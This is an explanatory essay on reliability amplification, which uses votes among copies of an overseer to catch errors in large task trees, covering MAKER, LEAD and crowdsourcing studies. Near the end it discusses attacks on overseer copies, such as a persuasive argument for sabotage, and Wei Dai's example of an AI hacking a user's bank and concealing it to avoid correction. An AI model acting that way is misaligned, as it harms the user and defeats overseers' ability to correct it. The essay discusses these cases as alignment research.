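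Brun and colleagues also tested the methods on 200 machines in PlanetLab, a worldwide network for computing experiments. They made the machines return wrong results 30% of the time, and some machines also had faults that the researchers had not introduced. The amount of computation and the success rate of every voting method fitted the formulas if each machine was right between 64% and 67% of the time. This supports the formulas for computers with mostly random faults. But the researchers introduced most of those faults themselves, so the experiment could not show whether an overseer's mistakes would be independent.

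### Votes for a million-node tree

When each node has its own vote, the group's failure rate replaces ε in the formula for the chance of any failure in a tree. The table gives the results for the six-level tree when each copy has a 1% error rate.

| Rule at each node | Average consultations per node | Failure rate of one node | Chance that any node fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 100% |
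| Fixed vote of five | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.998% |
| Fixed vote of seven | 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 32% |
| Fixed vote of nine | 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1.34% |
| Fixed vote of eleven | 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 0.05% |
| First to ahead by 3 | 3.06 | 1 in 970,000 | 68% |
| First to ahead by 4 | 4.08 | 1 in 96 million | 1.15% |
| First to ahead by 5 | 5.10 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 0.01% |

A lead of four is slightly safer than a fixed vote of nine and uses about 4.5 million consultations for the whole tree instead of 10 million. Much of this reduction comes from stopping early, since a vote of nine that stops once five copies agree would need about 5.6 million. In Taylor's model of an AI that learns to predict a human, training alone would need about a trillion times as many human answers to cut each node's error rate as much as a lead of four does.

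Larger trees need only slightly more copies per node. When ε is small, a lead of k leaves each node with a failure rate of about (ε/(1 − ε))<sup>k</sup>. To keep the chance of any failure in N nodes below a small target δ, k must be at least about

ln(N/δ) / ln((1 − ε)/ε).

The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the tree's size. At ε = 1%, adding two levels multiplies the number of nodes by about 100, while raising the lead by one vote divides each node's failure rate by 99. A tree two levels deep needs a lead of two to keep the chance of any failure at about 1.1%. A lead of five keeps it at about 1.2% for eight levels and 111 million nodes, as does a lead of seven for twelve levels and more than a trillion nodes. The number of copies in a fixed vote also grows logarithmically, but faster, because each extra pair of copies reduces the failure rate by a factor of less than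 30.

The overseer's own error rate has a much larger effect on the number of consultations. With an error rate of 1%, keeping the chance of any failure in the six-level tree under 1% requires a lead of five and about 5 consultations per node. An error rate of 10% requires a lead of nine and about 11 consultations per node, and 40% requires a lead of 46 and 230 consultations. At 49%, just inside Condorcet's threshold, each node requires a lead of 463 and about 23,000 consultations.

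## Where should the votes be taken, and how many consultations do they cost?

The calculation for the million-node tree assumed a vote at every node, with one winning answer that every copy on the level above would use. A program could instead run several complete trees and vote once on their final answers, or it could vote at every node but let each copy collect its own subanswers. Both alternatives usually need far more consultations for the same reliability. The comparisons here still assume that copies fail independently, that all wrong votes match, and that a copy's answer is bad if any answer it relies on is bad.

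### Voting on complete trees

The simplest arrangement is to run the whole tree three times and take the majority of the final answers, because nothing inside the tree has to change. It works badly for large trees. If each copy has a 1% error rate, all 1,000 nodes of a tree succeed with probability 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about one in 23,000. At least two of the three trees would be right about once in 180 million attempts.

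The result would be better if no two wrong answers matched, because the first answer to appear twice would be right. But finding it would take about 46,000 trees on average, or 46 million consultations. For a yes-or-no question, voting among trees helps only if a complete tree is right more than half the time, which is Condorcet's threshold. If each node has a 1% error rate, trees of more than 68 nodes fall below that threshold.

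Voting at each node is better than voting among complete trees, even when the trees are fairly reliable. Suppose a tree has 1,000 nodes and each copy fails once in 100,000 consultations. One tree fails about 1% of the time, and a vote among three trees fails about 0.03% of the time. A vote among three copies at every node uses the same 3,000 consultations and fails about 0.00003% of the time. A vote among trees can fail when two trees each have a failure at any node, but a vote at a node fails only if two copies fail on the same question.

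Engineers faced the same choice with early computers. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) considered a machine that has to run for as long as its average time to failure. A single machine has a 37% chance of lasting that long. By their formula, three machines with one vote on the output have only a 31% chance. If the designers instead split the machine into 60 modules, build each module three times and vote on each module's output, the chance rises to 95%.

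That figure assumes perfect voting circuits. If each voting circuit works 99.9% of the time, reaching 95% reliability takes 67 modules and about 3.2 times the original hardware. The highest possible reliability is 98.8%, with 1,000 modules and six times the original hardware. Splitting the machine further makes it less reliable, because the extra voting circuits cause more failures than they correct. A short program that counts matching answers is close to a perfect voter, but an approval vote is less reliable because it depends on the copies' own judgment. Holding approval votes too often could therefore also do more harm than good.

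Language models also do poorly when everything has to be right in one attempt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight reasoning models pairs of unrelated mathematics problems. On average, the models solved both problems in 8.2% of single attempts. With up to 128 attempts, at least one solved both problems for 33.3% of the pairs. This is an easier standard than a vote, which also has to pick out the right attempt. One attempt may often solve the first problem and another the second, but starting again from scratch discards both solutions.

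### Giving each copy its own subtree

Voting at every node can stop a bad answer before it spreads. In the most cautious version, each copy chooses its own subquestions and sends each one to a new group of copies. The three copies at the root rely on three separate sets of subanswers, so a bad subanswer can mislead only one of them.

Voting multiplies the number of consultations by a larger factor at each level. If each group has r copies, the root takes r consultations instead of one. Each of those r copies asks ten subquestions, and each subquestion goes to r more copies, so the next level takes 10r<sup>2</sup> consultations instead of 10. At depth d, voting multiplies the number of consultations by r<sup>d+1</sup>. For r = 3 and d = 6, this is 3<sup>7</sup>, or 2,187. Most of the nodes are at the bottom, so the total rises by nearly as much, from 1.1 million consultations to 2.26 billion.

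In return, three copies per group go a long way. Let v be the probability that a voted subanswer is bad. A copy that uses ten of them gives a bad answer with probability

g = 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − v)<sup>10</sup>,

and a vote among three such copies is bad with probability 3g<sup>2</sup> − 2g<sup>3</sup>. At ε = 1%, a voted answer on the bottom level is bad 0.03% of the time. One level up the figure is 0.05%, and at the root of the six-level tree it is only 0.13%.

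John von Neumann analysed a similar construction in *Probabilistic Logics*, his 1952 lectures on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. His design used three copies of everything that fed into a component and took majority votes on the results. Because the voting components could also fail, he needed each component to fail less than 0.73% of the time to keep errors under control at any network depth. But every extra layer tripled the number of components, and he concluded the procedure was "impractical".

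The overseer's tree has a similar limit. With ten subquestions per copy and groups of three, errors stay under control at any depth only if ε is below about 0.85%. At 1%, they build up slowly at first, then quickly. The final answer is bad 1% of the time with twelve levels, 19% with fourteen and 96% with fifteen.

Von Neumann instead proposed carrying each signal on a bundle of parallel lines. After each operation, a round of majority votes brings most of the lines back into agreement. The bundle stays the same width at every layer, so the hardware no longer triples with each layer.

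### Sharing the winning subanswers

An amplification tree can make the corresponding saving by voting on each subquestion once and giving the winning answer to every copy that needs it. Voting then multiplies the number of consultations only by r, whatever the tree's depth. With three copies at each of 1,000 nodes and a 1% error rate per copy, the chance that any vote goes wrong is about 26%. With five copies it is about 1%, and with seven it is 0.03%. Running the five-copy tree three times and voting on the final answers would also give about 0.03%, but would take 15,000 consultations instead of 7,000.

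The table compares the arrangements for the six-level tree of 1,111,111 nodes, again with ε = 1%.

| Arrangement | Consultations | Chance of a bad final answer |
|---|---|---|
| No voting | 1.1 million | practically 100% |
| Three complete trees, one vote at the end | 3.3 million | practically 100% |
| Three copies per node, separate subtrees | 2.26 billion | 0.13% |
| Three copies per node, shared subanswers | 3.3 million | practically 100% |
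| Eleven copies per node, shared subanswers | 12.2 million | 0.05% |

With three copies per node, separate subtrees are far more reliable than shared subanswers. When copies share a wrong subanswer, they all start from the same mistake, and voting among them can't correct it unless they notice it. But adding votes at each node makes wrong subanswers rare, and it takes far fewer consultations than giving every copy its own subtree. Separate subtrees need about 150 million consultations even if the third copy runs only when the first two disagree. First-to-ahead-by-5 voting with shared subanswers needs only 5.7 million and is more reliable.

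Copies can share subanswers only if they ask the same subquestions. To work out 351 × 5019, one copy might ask for 300 × 5019 and another for 351 × 5000, and neither can use the other's result. So the copies must agree on how to split the question before anyone answers the parts. If they vote on the split, each node that splits its question needs two votes, one on the split and one on the answer. A bad split then affects every copy, just as a bad subanswer does.

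Leaving the splitting and combining to a single copy would be risky. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a language model computed an MD5 hash, a digital fingerprint, through 196 dependent operations. Workers did the arithmetic, with a vote among three samples for each operation, while a single driver kept track of the intermediate values with no vote on its output. When a run failed, the driver had nearly always passed on the wrong values, and correcting the workers' arithmetic did not fix those runs. In a tree with 1,111 nodes, voting only on the bottom level would leave the 111 nodes above it without a vote. At a 1% error rate, at least one of those 111 would fail 67% of the time.

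Where a subanswer can be checked directly, retries can replace some of the votes. Liu and colleagues analyse a process that checks each step, tries again after a rejection, and keeps the first result that passes. In their example, a task has 100 steps, half of all attempts fail the check, and 0.02% of accepted results are wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the process succeeds at least 95.6% of the time and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average. Allowing more retries makes a step less likely to run out of attempts, but it does not make the accepted results more accurate. For a 99% chance that all 1,000 steps of a longer task are right, at most about one accepted result in 100,000 can be wrong.

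Repeating an unreliable check also takes fewer consultations if a result must pass only a majority of the checks rather than all of them. As the number of steps N grows, each result needs more checks, and a good result becomes less likely to pass them all. Requiring it to do so makes the total number of consultations grow faster than N log N. With a majority, the total grows in proportion to N log N, provided that good and bad results differ enough in how often they pass.

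Subanswers may also constrain one another, as the steps of a proof do. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, show that checks on groups of linked claims can settle claims that individual agents left open. But their theory covers only missing answers, such as when an agent times out. It assumes that every answer an agent gives is correct, so it excludes the confident wrong answers that voting is meant to catch.

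### A million steps without an error

The largest test of voting with shared results is an experiment that Meyerson and colleagues published in November 2025, using a system they call MAKER. The task was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. These form a chain instead of a tree, since each move starts from the position the last one left. In earlier experiments, language models working on the whole puzzle went wrong within a few hundred steps.

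MAKER treats every move as a separate question:

1. The program gives the language model the strategy, the previous move and the current position of all the disks.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position it leads to.
3. The program discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) or does not follow the required format, and asks again.
4. The program collects replies until one answer leads every other by three votes.
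5. The winning position becomes the starting point for the next move.

Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a relatively small OpenAI model that answers without long reasoning first. They first ran it twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong in both runs. They then chose a lead of three, the smallest that should give at least a 95% chance of completing the puzzle without an error. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a lead of two would leave a 65% chance of an error somewhere in the chain, compared with 0.1% for a lead of three.

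The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most steps needed only the first three votes, and the number of undecided steps then fell exponentially, so the late rounds added almost nothing to the total number of votes. A simpler rule that accepted the first answer to reach three votes would also have solved the puzzle.

Among the OpenAI models tested, o3-mini made the fewest errors per step, but gpt-4.1-mini was the better choice because its estimated cost for the whole task was far lower. Some reasoning models would have cost more even if they had made no mistakes and needed only one reply per step. The number of consultations is therefore a fair measure of cost only when every consultation has the same price.

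### What happens when one copy does several steps

Meyerson and colleagues also calculated how the cost grows. Let s be the number of steps, c the cost of generating one step, and p the probability of getting a step right. With a vote on every step, the expected cost is about

c × s × k/(2p − 1),

where k is the required lead. Since k grows with the logarithm of s, the total grows as s ln s. At a 1% error rate and with a 1% chance of failure for the whole task, a thousand times as many steps cost roughly 1,600 times as much. The votes on a step can run in parallel, so the time taken grows only in proportion to s.

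Suppose that each copy instead does m steps before a vote. All m steps are right with probability p<sup>m</sup>. The strongest rival is assumed to be a reply with one particular mistake and m − 1 right steps, which has probability (1 − p)p<sup>m−1</sup>. The right answer is still p/(1 − p) times as likely as this rival, so the required lead hardly changes. But most long replies contain some other mistake and match neither candidate, so they add to the cost without bringing the vote closer to an end. The expected cost becomes about

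c × s × k/(p<sup>m−1</sup>(2p − 1)).

The number of consultations therefore grows exponentially with m, the number of steps between votes. At a 1% error rate, voting after every 10 steps takes about 9% more consultations than voting after every step. Voting after every 100 steps takes 2.7 times as many, and after every 1,000 steps about 23,000 times as many, because a run of 1,000 steps, like a complete tree of 1,000 nodes, is almost never free of failures. Taking a few steps between votes adds few consultations, though, which is useful if passing work from one copy to the next causes errors of its own.

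### What gets lost between steps

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, describe the choice of step size as a trade-off. A model that carries out a long task alone tends to make more mistakes as the record of its work grows. A new copy avoids this but depends on what the previous copy passes on. They tested the trade-off with one language model reconciling a ledger of transactions. They measured the two effects separately and used the results to predict that copies handling five transactions each would do better than one model working alone on ledgers of more than about 10 transactions. The copies did do better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, the three lengths they tried.

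Voting within a step can't restore information that the previous step left out, because every copy receives the same incomplete notes. If each handoff had a one-in-a-million chance of losing something essential, a chain as long as MAKER's would fail 65% of the time, even if every vote were perfect. MAKER avoids this problem because a short list can record the positions of all 20 disks. An overseer can rarely record everything it understands about a difficult question so briefly.

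The losses can be large in much shorter chains. In *The Decomposition Tax* (2026), dividing a task into stages lowered a language model's accuracy by up to 40.5 percentage points, mainly because later stages no longer saw the original problem. Lengthening the prompt with filler text instead of the problem recovered none of the lost accuracy on a set of difficult arithmetic problems. The paper recommends showing the problem again to the stage that follows the lossy handoff. In an amplification tree, this would mean giving each copy more than its own subquestion, which would make every consultation longer and use more compute.

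### Errors that recurred at the same step

MAKER's success also depended on how its errors were spread across the steps. If every step had an error rate of one in 1,000 and the errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong at only about one step in the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such steps when they allowed replies of up to 2,048 tokens and used a program that repaired badly formatted ones. Some positions were harder for the model than others, for no obvious reason.

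Discarding suspicious replies helped mainly by reducing these double errors at the same step. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model had made an early mistake and then argued in circles, but they were too rare to change the average error rate much. Discarding replies also means more attempts per vote. If only a fraction v of the replies are acceptable, each vote takes 1/v attempts on average.

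Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The right move was to take disk 2 from the third peg. The program listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in the published examples of wrong replies, the model mistook the first disk listed, disk 14, for the top one. It therefore overlooked disk 2 and moved disk 13 onto that peg. Some replies put disk 13 at the start of the list and others at the end, so the same misreading produced two different answers and split the wrong votes. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew more replies.

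Both wrong answers left a larger disk on top of a smaller one. Checking them against the rules would have caught this, but the format check only confirmed that each disk appeared exactly once. An overseer's question seldom has rules this clear, so a rule check is often unavailable.

The experiment shows that voting can keep a very long chain of routine steps free of errors. It does not show that a model could have found the strategy, which the prompt supplied, or that voting would work for steps with more than one good answer. The researchers also knew the right move at every step, so they could measure the error rate in advance. The steps were unusually uniform, too. On Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which some steps are much harder than others, *LEAD* (2026) found voting on each step insufficient.

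A smaller experiment by Meyerson and colleagues comes closer to an amplification tree, because the copies also had to decide how to divide the problem. The task was to multiply two five- or six-digit numbers. Several copies of gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to split each problem into two simpler ones, and other copies voted on the proposals. The system then solved the parts, splitting them again where necessary, and copies voted on the answers and on how to combine them. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones. This shows that copies can sometimes agree on subquestions by voting, although multiplication still has a single right answer.

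### Less time to think

MAKER's copies never communicated with one another. Christiano pointed out that in his three-copy scheme, discussion and voting leave each copy less time to work on the question itself. Ordinary redundant computation doesn't have this problem, because running a program three times does not shorten any of the runs.

For simple mistakes, the loss may be acceptable. Suppose the shorter working time raises a copy's error rate from 1% to 2%. A majority of three is then wrong about 0.12% of the time. That is worse than the 0.03% for three copies with 1% error rates, but still much better than the 1% for one copy with the full eight hours. The benefit disappears only when each copy's error rate reaches about 5.9%.

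But if a question takes a copy all eight hours, there may be no good proposal to vote for after six. The overseer could split the question into smaller parts, but that makes the tree larger. Adding one level with ten subquestions per node makes the tree about ten times as large, while the votes needed at each node hardly increase. The lost time would therefore add far more consultations than the extra votes would.

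### When the overseers are people

Human time is much scarcer than model runs. In Ought's description of amplification, each worker has 15 minutes per task. At that rate, the six-level tree without voting would take about 278,000 hours, or 139 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. First-to-ahead-by-4 voting with shared subanswers would raise this to about 570 years, and three copies with separate subtrees would raise it to about 280,000 years. This is one reason to train a model to imitate the human's part. Three people could then vote on each of the tens of thousands of training examples, while copies of the model vote in the tree.

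Research on paid online work gives an idea of how many human answers a reliable result needs. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, analysed questions with two possible answers and workers of varying reliability. They describe a crowd by a number q, the average of (2p − 1)<sup>2</sup> over all workers, where p is a worker's probability of being right. q is 1 if every worker is always right and 0 if everyone guesses. Copies that are each right 99% of the time have a q of 0.96.

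With the best possible method, the number of answers needed per question to reach an error rate ε grows in proportion to (1/q) log(1/ε). A plain majority vote can need (1/q<sup>2</sup>) log(1/ε), because it gives careful workers no more weight than people who guess. Karger and colleagues' method assigns each worker a batch of questions and gives more weight to workers who agree with the others more often. It recalculates the answers and the weights in turn until they settle.

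In an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, 28 workers judged which of two colours was closer to a third. The estimated value of q was about 0.175. The paper's method began to beat a majority vote at about eight answers per question.

A crowd with the same q could consist of 17.5% perfect workers and 82.5% who guess. Even if we knew who was guessing, we would need 21 answers per question for a 1% error rate, because some questions would get only guesses. A plain majority vote would need about 170. For an error rate of one in a million, we would need 69 answers even with that knowledge. Independent overseers who are each right 99% of the time reach that error rate with a lead of about three votes.

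Karger and colleagues also found that choosing each new question in light of the answers so far reduces the number of answers needed by at most a constant factor in the worst case. Stopping a vote early can still save a useful number of answers, as it does in first-to-ahead-by-k voting, but it doesn't change how the number needed grows as q falls. The result assumes that workers come and go and that nobody can identify the good ones and rehire them. A project with a permanent staff of overseers could identify the reliable ones and spend most of its budget on them.

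## What happens on questions that defeat most copies?

Even reliable overseers find some questions harder than others. Voting removes almost all failures if each copy has an independent 1% chance of failing on every question, but it removes none if every copy fails on the same 1% of questions. The average error rate is 1% in both cases, so we can't tell from the average alone whether voting will help.

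### Where independent errors come from

A deterministic program, like the memoizer in Christiano's code, always gives the same output for the same input. Running it again can reveal a hardware fault, but a bug in the code will produce the same wrong answer in every run. Voting therefore needs some source of variation between the copies.

Copies of a language model differ mainly because of sampling. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the surrounding program draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw varies. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most likely token, so every copy gives the same reply, barring small numerical differences between runs. At higher temperatures, copies may take different routes through a problem and make different mistakes.

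Sampling doesn't add knowledge. Suppose a model gives the right one-token answer a probability of 30% and a wrong one 70%. Raising the temperature moves both closer to 50%, but the wrong answer stays ahead and still wins a vote over many samples. If the model reasons at length before answering, changing the temperature can change which final answer is most common, for better or worse.

A person's answers vary with circumstances. They may be tired, misread a number, or think of a poor approach first. Christiano's copy that turns incorrigible on one day in a million is an extreme case. Asking the same person three times captures little of this variation, because the person remembers the first answer. The copies in HCH start afresh, but they share the same education and mistaken beliefs. If the person wrongly believes that salt dissolves better than sugar, every copy will believe it too.

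The wording of a question can also vary between copies, even when the copies themselves are deterministic.

These sources can make errors independent on any one question without making them independent across questions. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes each question as having its own hidden success rate, with each attempt succeeding independently at that rate. Bay and Yearick measured the remaining dependence between a language model's attempts at the same problem and found it was near zero. Failures still cluster because success rates are far lower on some questions than on others.

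### The same average with a different outcome

Suppose copies fail 90% of the time on 1% of questions and 0.1% of the time on the rest. A single copy's average error rate is 0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 1%. For questions with two possible answers, the table compares the results of voting among these copies with those of an overseer whose error rate is 1% on every question.

| Copies voting | Failure rate on easy questions | Failure rate on hard questions | Overall failure rate | Overall failure rate if every question had a 1% error rate |
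|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 90% | 0.999% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.0003% | 97.2% | 0.972% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.000001% | 99.1% | 0.991% | 0.001% |
| 9 | practically 0% | 99.9% | 0.999% | 0.0000012% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% | 1% | 0% |

A vote of three removes nearly all the failures on easy questions, which made up 0.099 percentage points of the single copy's error rate. But it adds 0.072 points to the error rate on hard questions, where a majority of three is less likely to be right than a single copy. Larger votes barely reduce errors further on the easy questions and add more on the hard ones. With unlimited copies, the group is certain to fail on any question that each copy gets wrong more than half the time.

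*Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) derives this pattern from a mathematical model in which questions are either easy or hard. Depending on the mixture, accuracy can rise with the first few votes and then fall, or fall first and then rise. A trial with three copies may therefore be a poor predictor of how accurate thirty would be.

If 1% of questions are hard and they turn up at random, a tree with 111 nodes contains at least one hard question 67% of the time. The tree fails about that often whether its nodes use unlimited votes or none. For a tree of 1,111,111 nodes to have less than a 1% chance of containing a hard question, no more than about one question in 110 million can be hard, regardless of how many copies vote at each node.

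Stopping rules don't expose the problem either. On a hard question in this example, voting until one answer leads by four picks the wrong answer more than 99.9% of the time, after an average of about five consultations, compared with about four for an easy question. The votes are nearly unanimous in both cases.

Asking each test question twice gives much more information than the average error rate alone. If every question had a 1% error rate, both copies would fail on one question in 10,000, whereas in the mixture they both fail on about 81 in 10,000. But this test can miss rare hard questions. The pilot run for MAKER, the million-step Towers of Hanoi experiment, found no double failures in 10,000 random steps. At 95% confidence, the model could still have always failed on up to about 300 steps in the whole puzzle.

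Testing the overseer on many different questions measures the average error rate far better than repeating one question the same number of times. Bay and Yearick use a result from survey sampling, where members of one household give less information than the same number of strangers. If ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same question, n attempts give as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is never more than 1/ρ. In the mixture, ρ is about 0.81, so a thousand attempts at one question give only as much information as about 1.2 independent ones.

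### Voting on hard questions in practice

*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves the converse of List and Goodin's theorem for plurality voting. If some wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the chance that the vote returns the right answer goes to zero as the number of samples grows. A large vote can therefore be right only on questions where the model's most common answer is right, a limit that Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling. In their analysis, the vote settles within a few dozen samples, although the chance that at least one sample is right keeps rising.

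In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often voting lowers accuracy. He drew at least 64 answers per question from each of two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. For each question, he compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample.

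| Model | Single-sample accuracy | Accuracy of a 64-sample vote | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

Average accuracy rose slightly even though voting lowered accuracy on most questions. Voting can lower accuracy by at most 10 percentage points on a question the model gets right 10% of the time, but can raise it by up to 40 points on one it gets right 60% of the time. The largest loss on any question was 47 points, and the largest gain was 70. Voting also lowered accuracy on a high proportion of the 151 questions that Bahuguna analysed after fixing his predictions.

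Both models are weak on this test, and an overseer worth amplifying should be right much more often. Voting would then do harm on a smaller share of questions, but the mechanism would be the same. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) sorted questions into five bands of difficulty and found that voting helped on easy questions and was neutral or harmful on hard ones. The average effect was positive only because easy questions dominated it.

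### Chance failures and attacks

Rohin Shah asked what could cause a failure that doesn't depend on the input. In his comment on Christiano's original post, he first pointed out that the scheme seems to need a small probability of failure on any given input, since voting does harm on questions that defeat most copies. He recognised those questions as a matter for security amplification, but in his summary of the scheme for the Alignment Newsletter he still wrote that he was "pretty confused about what problem this technique is trying to protect against".

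Christiano replied that the assumption was part of the definition, since a benign policy has to be benign on all inputs. The overseer in the mixture is therefore at least 90% away from benign, not 1%, because on a hard question its behaviour differs from that of any benign policy 90% of the time. Reliability amplification was not meant to fix such an overseer.

That settles the objection to the formal problem, but reliability amplification still needs an overseer that rarely fails on any question it will receive. Christiano relies on security amplification to provide one, since reliability amplification deals only with failures that happen by chance. If ten copies had all heard the same persuasive argument for sabotage, a vote among them would approve the sabotage.

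Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find a bad input. He gives less weight to the share of inputs that are bad, because an adversary searches for them deliberately. He argues that if finding one is exponentially difficult, the system won't encounter one in practice. But even without an adversary, a tree of a million ordinary questions may include a hard one by chance, so the share of hard questions also matters.

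### Splitting a dangerous query into simpler ones

Christiano's proposed remedy is to keep any copy from handling a dangerous query whole. A group splits the query into simpler pieces, and splits those again, until the pieces are too simple to split. He hopes that even the simplest attack on an individual copy is more complex than any of these final pieces. If so, an attack on the group would reach its members only as harmless pieces. Building groups out of such groups would further raise the complexity an attack needs, until no attack was feasible.

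This depends on a measure of complexity. Christiano imagines a person choosing queries at random, using a mixture of strategies. If the person would choose query Q with probability µ(Q), the complexity of Q is −log µ(Q), so rarely chosen queries are complex. Half the time, the person thinks of a larger query and picks one of its subqueries. A subquery shared by many larger queries is therefore relatively likely to be chosen and counts as simple. For example, "When did this event happen?" could help answer whether the event caused the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu.

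If each query has 16 subqueries, a subquery counts as simpler than the original query as long as nobody could guess the original from it with more than a 1 in 32 chance of being right. Each subquery must in effect leave out about five bits of information about the original. Christiano expected somebody to find a better definition, but this one shows why small pieces with little context should be safer.

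He also suggested searching for attacks to check whether simple queries are safe. One person producing a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would make about 200,000 a year, and ten people would make two million. He thought a team with some automation could test 100 million (10<sup>8</sup>) random queries. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10<sup>8</sup> queries would contain no attack on a careful overseer, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10<sup>30</sup>.

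Splitting a question into pieces can make voting reliable against ordinary mistakes. Suppose copies fail 90% of the time on a whole question but only 1% of the time on each of ten pieces. If five copies vote on each piece, at least one piece comes out wrong only about 0.01% of the time. This assumes that the copies split the question and combine the answers correctly.

In Christiano's detailed procedure, called meta-execution, the copies work on a tree of short messages, each of which may point to other messages, and decide what should happen next. They never read the whole input. To process a sentence, for example, a copy might see only that it is a list of words, and ask other copies about individual words.

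Christiano illustrates how the protection is hoped to work with an agent that fails whenever it reads or thinks of the phrase "not playing solitaire". If a sentence containing the phrase arrives in pieces, no copy has to read the whole phrase. The copies could still produce it while working on the answer, so he proposes randomising their behaviour to make it hard for an attacker to force any particular unusual phrase. The phrase may still turn up by chance in a long computation, but reliability amplification could handle that small remaining probability because the copies would no longer all fail at once.

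He later added a note to his post on security amplification saying that meta-execution can't work on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible. Nobody has shown that splitting removes systematic failures in general, so it remains a research direction.

Splitting tasks can also introduce systematic failures. Christiano accepts that it loses some abilities, such as translation. A translator's knowledge of French may work only on whole sentences, so a group in which nobody sees the whole sentence will translate badly. Wei Dai argues in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) that understanding a request and keeping its author in control also depend on knowledge that people can apply only to whole tasks. An overseer that works on small pieces would read requests too literally without noticing that they were ambiguous. Every copy would lack the same context, so voting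 would not correct the misreading.

One of Dai's examples is an AI that is told to make money and hacks into the user's bank, not knowing that the user would object. Christiano answered that this would be a failure of competence and could probably be avoided. He would call the AI incorrigible only if it concealed the hack to avoid correction or cut back its usual ways of informing people. He called Dai's argument "a reasonable but not decisive objection". He hopes to find a core of simple reasoning that never leads an AI to resist correction and that becomes more competent as amplification continues. Nobody in the exchange could present such a core, and both men wanted to see experiments.

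### Steps that most copies get wrong

Experiments on puzzles show how a few hard questions can defeat a vote even when each question is small. In *LEAD*, published in March 2026, Denys Pushkin and Emmanuel Abbé compared Towers of Hanoi with Checkers Jumping. Checkers Jumping starts with a row of n red checkers, an empty cell, and n blue checkers. The player swaps the two colours by sliding checkers forward into the empty cell or jumping them over a checker of the other colour. The solution takes (n + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13.

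As in MAKER, the prompt supplied the strategy, and a language model worked out one move at a time and the resulting position. OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong no more than 8% of the time on any step of Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, it was almost always right on most steps, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour, it was wrong more than half the time on a few steps.

One step that most copies get wrong is enough to ruin a chain. If each copy has a 60% chance of error on that step and all wrong answers match, voting until one answer leads by three votes gets the step right only 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten lowers this to 1.7%.

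The errors came mainly from carrying out a move, and seldom from choosing it. In the examples that Pushkin and Abbé inspected, o4-mini tended to drop a checker when it copied a long row of identical letters, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one. In both cases the new board had the wrong number of cells, so a program that counted cells would have rejected those replies.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, also called LEAD, lets a copy look beyond the current step:

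1. Several copies independently predict the next move from the current position alone.
2. If they all agree, the program accepts the move.
3. If they disagree, the program asks for runs of eight moves, some starting from the current position and others from the one before it.
4. It discards any run that contradicts the moves already made.
5. Each remaining run votes for the move that it contains for the current step, until one move leads by three votes.

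They ran each method 50 times with o4-mini. The table shows how often it completed the puzzle without an error.

| Method | 11 checkers of each colour | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy per step | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| First-to-ahead-by-3 vote on each step | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

Starting a model a few moves earlier can help it get a hard step right. In a larger puzzle, with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two or three moves earlier. Runs that began correctly also tended to stay correct, which explains why it helps to discard runs that contradict earlier moves.

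Combining starting points mattered most. When o4-mini used only runs from the current position, its success rate with 12 checkers of each colour fell from 56% to 4%, and with 13 it fell from 76% to zero. A designer who compared only average error rates would have rejected looking eight moves ahead, which made o4-mini slightly less accurate on average by adding errors on easy steps. But o4-mini completed more puzzles this way, because it was more accurate on the few steps that had been stopping it.

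LEAD used about 7 million tokens per attempt with 13 checkers of each colour, compared with 1.5 million for voting on each step. LEAD also depends on at least one copy disagreeing. If each copy makes a particular mistake 90% of the time, 17 copies will all make it about 17% of the time, and in those cases the program will accept the wrong move without looking ahead. Pushkin and Abbé ran into this problem with GPT-5.2 on puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour. They raised the number of initial predictions to 70, and LEAD then succeeded in 80% of attempts.

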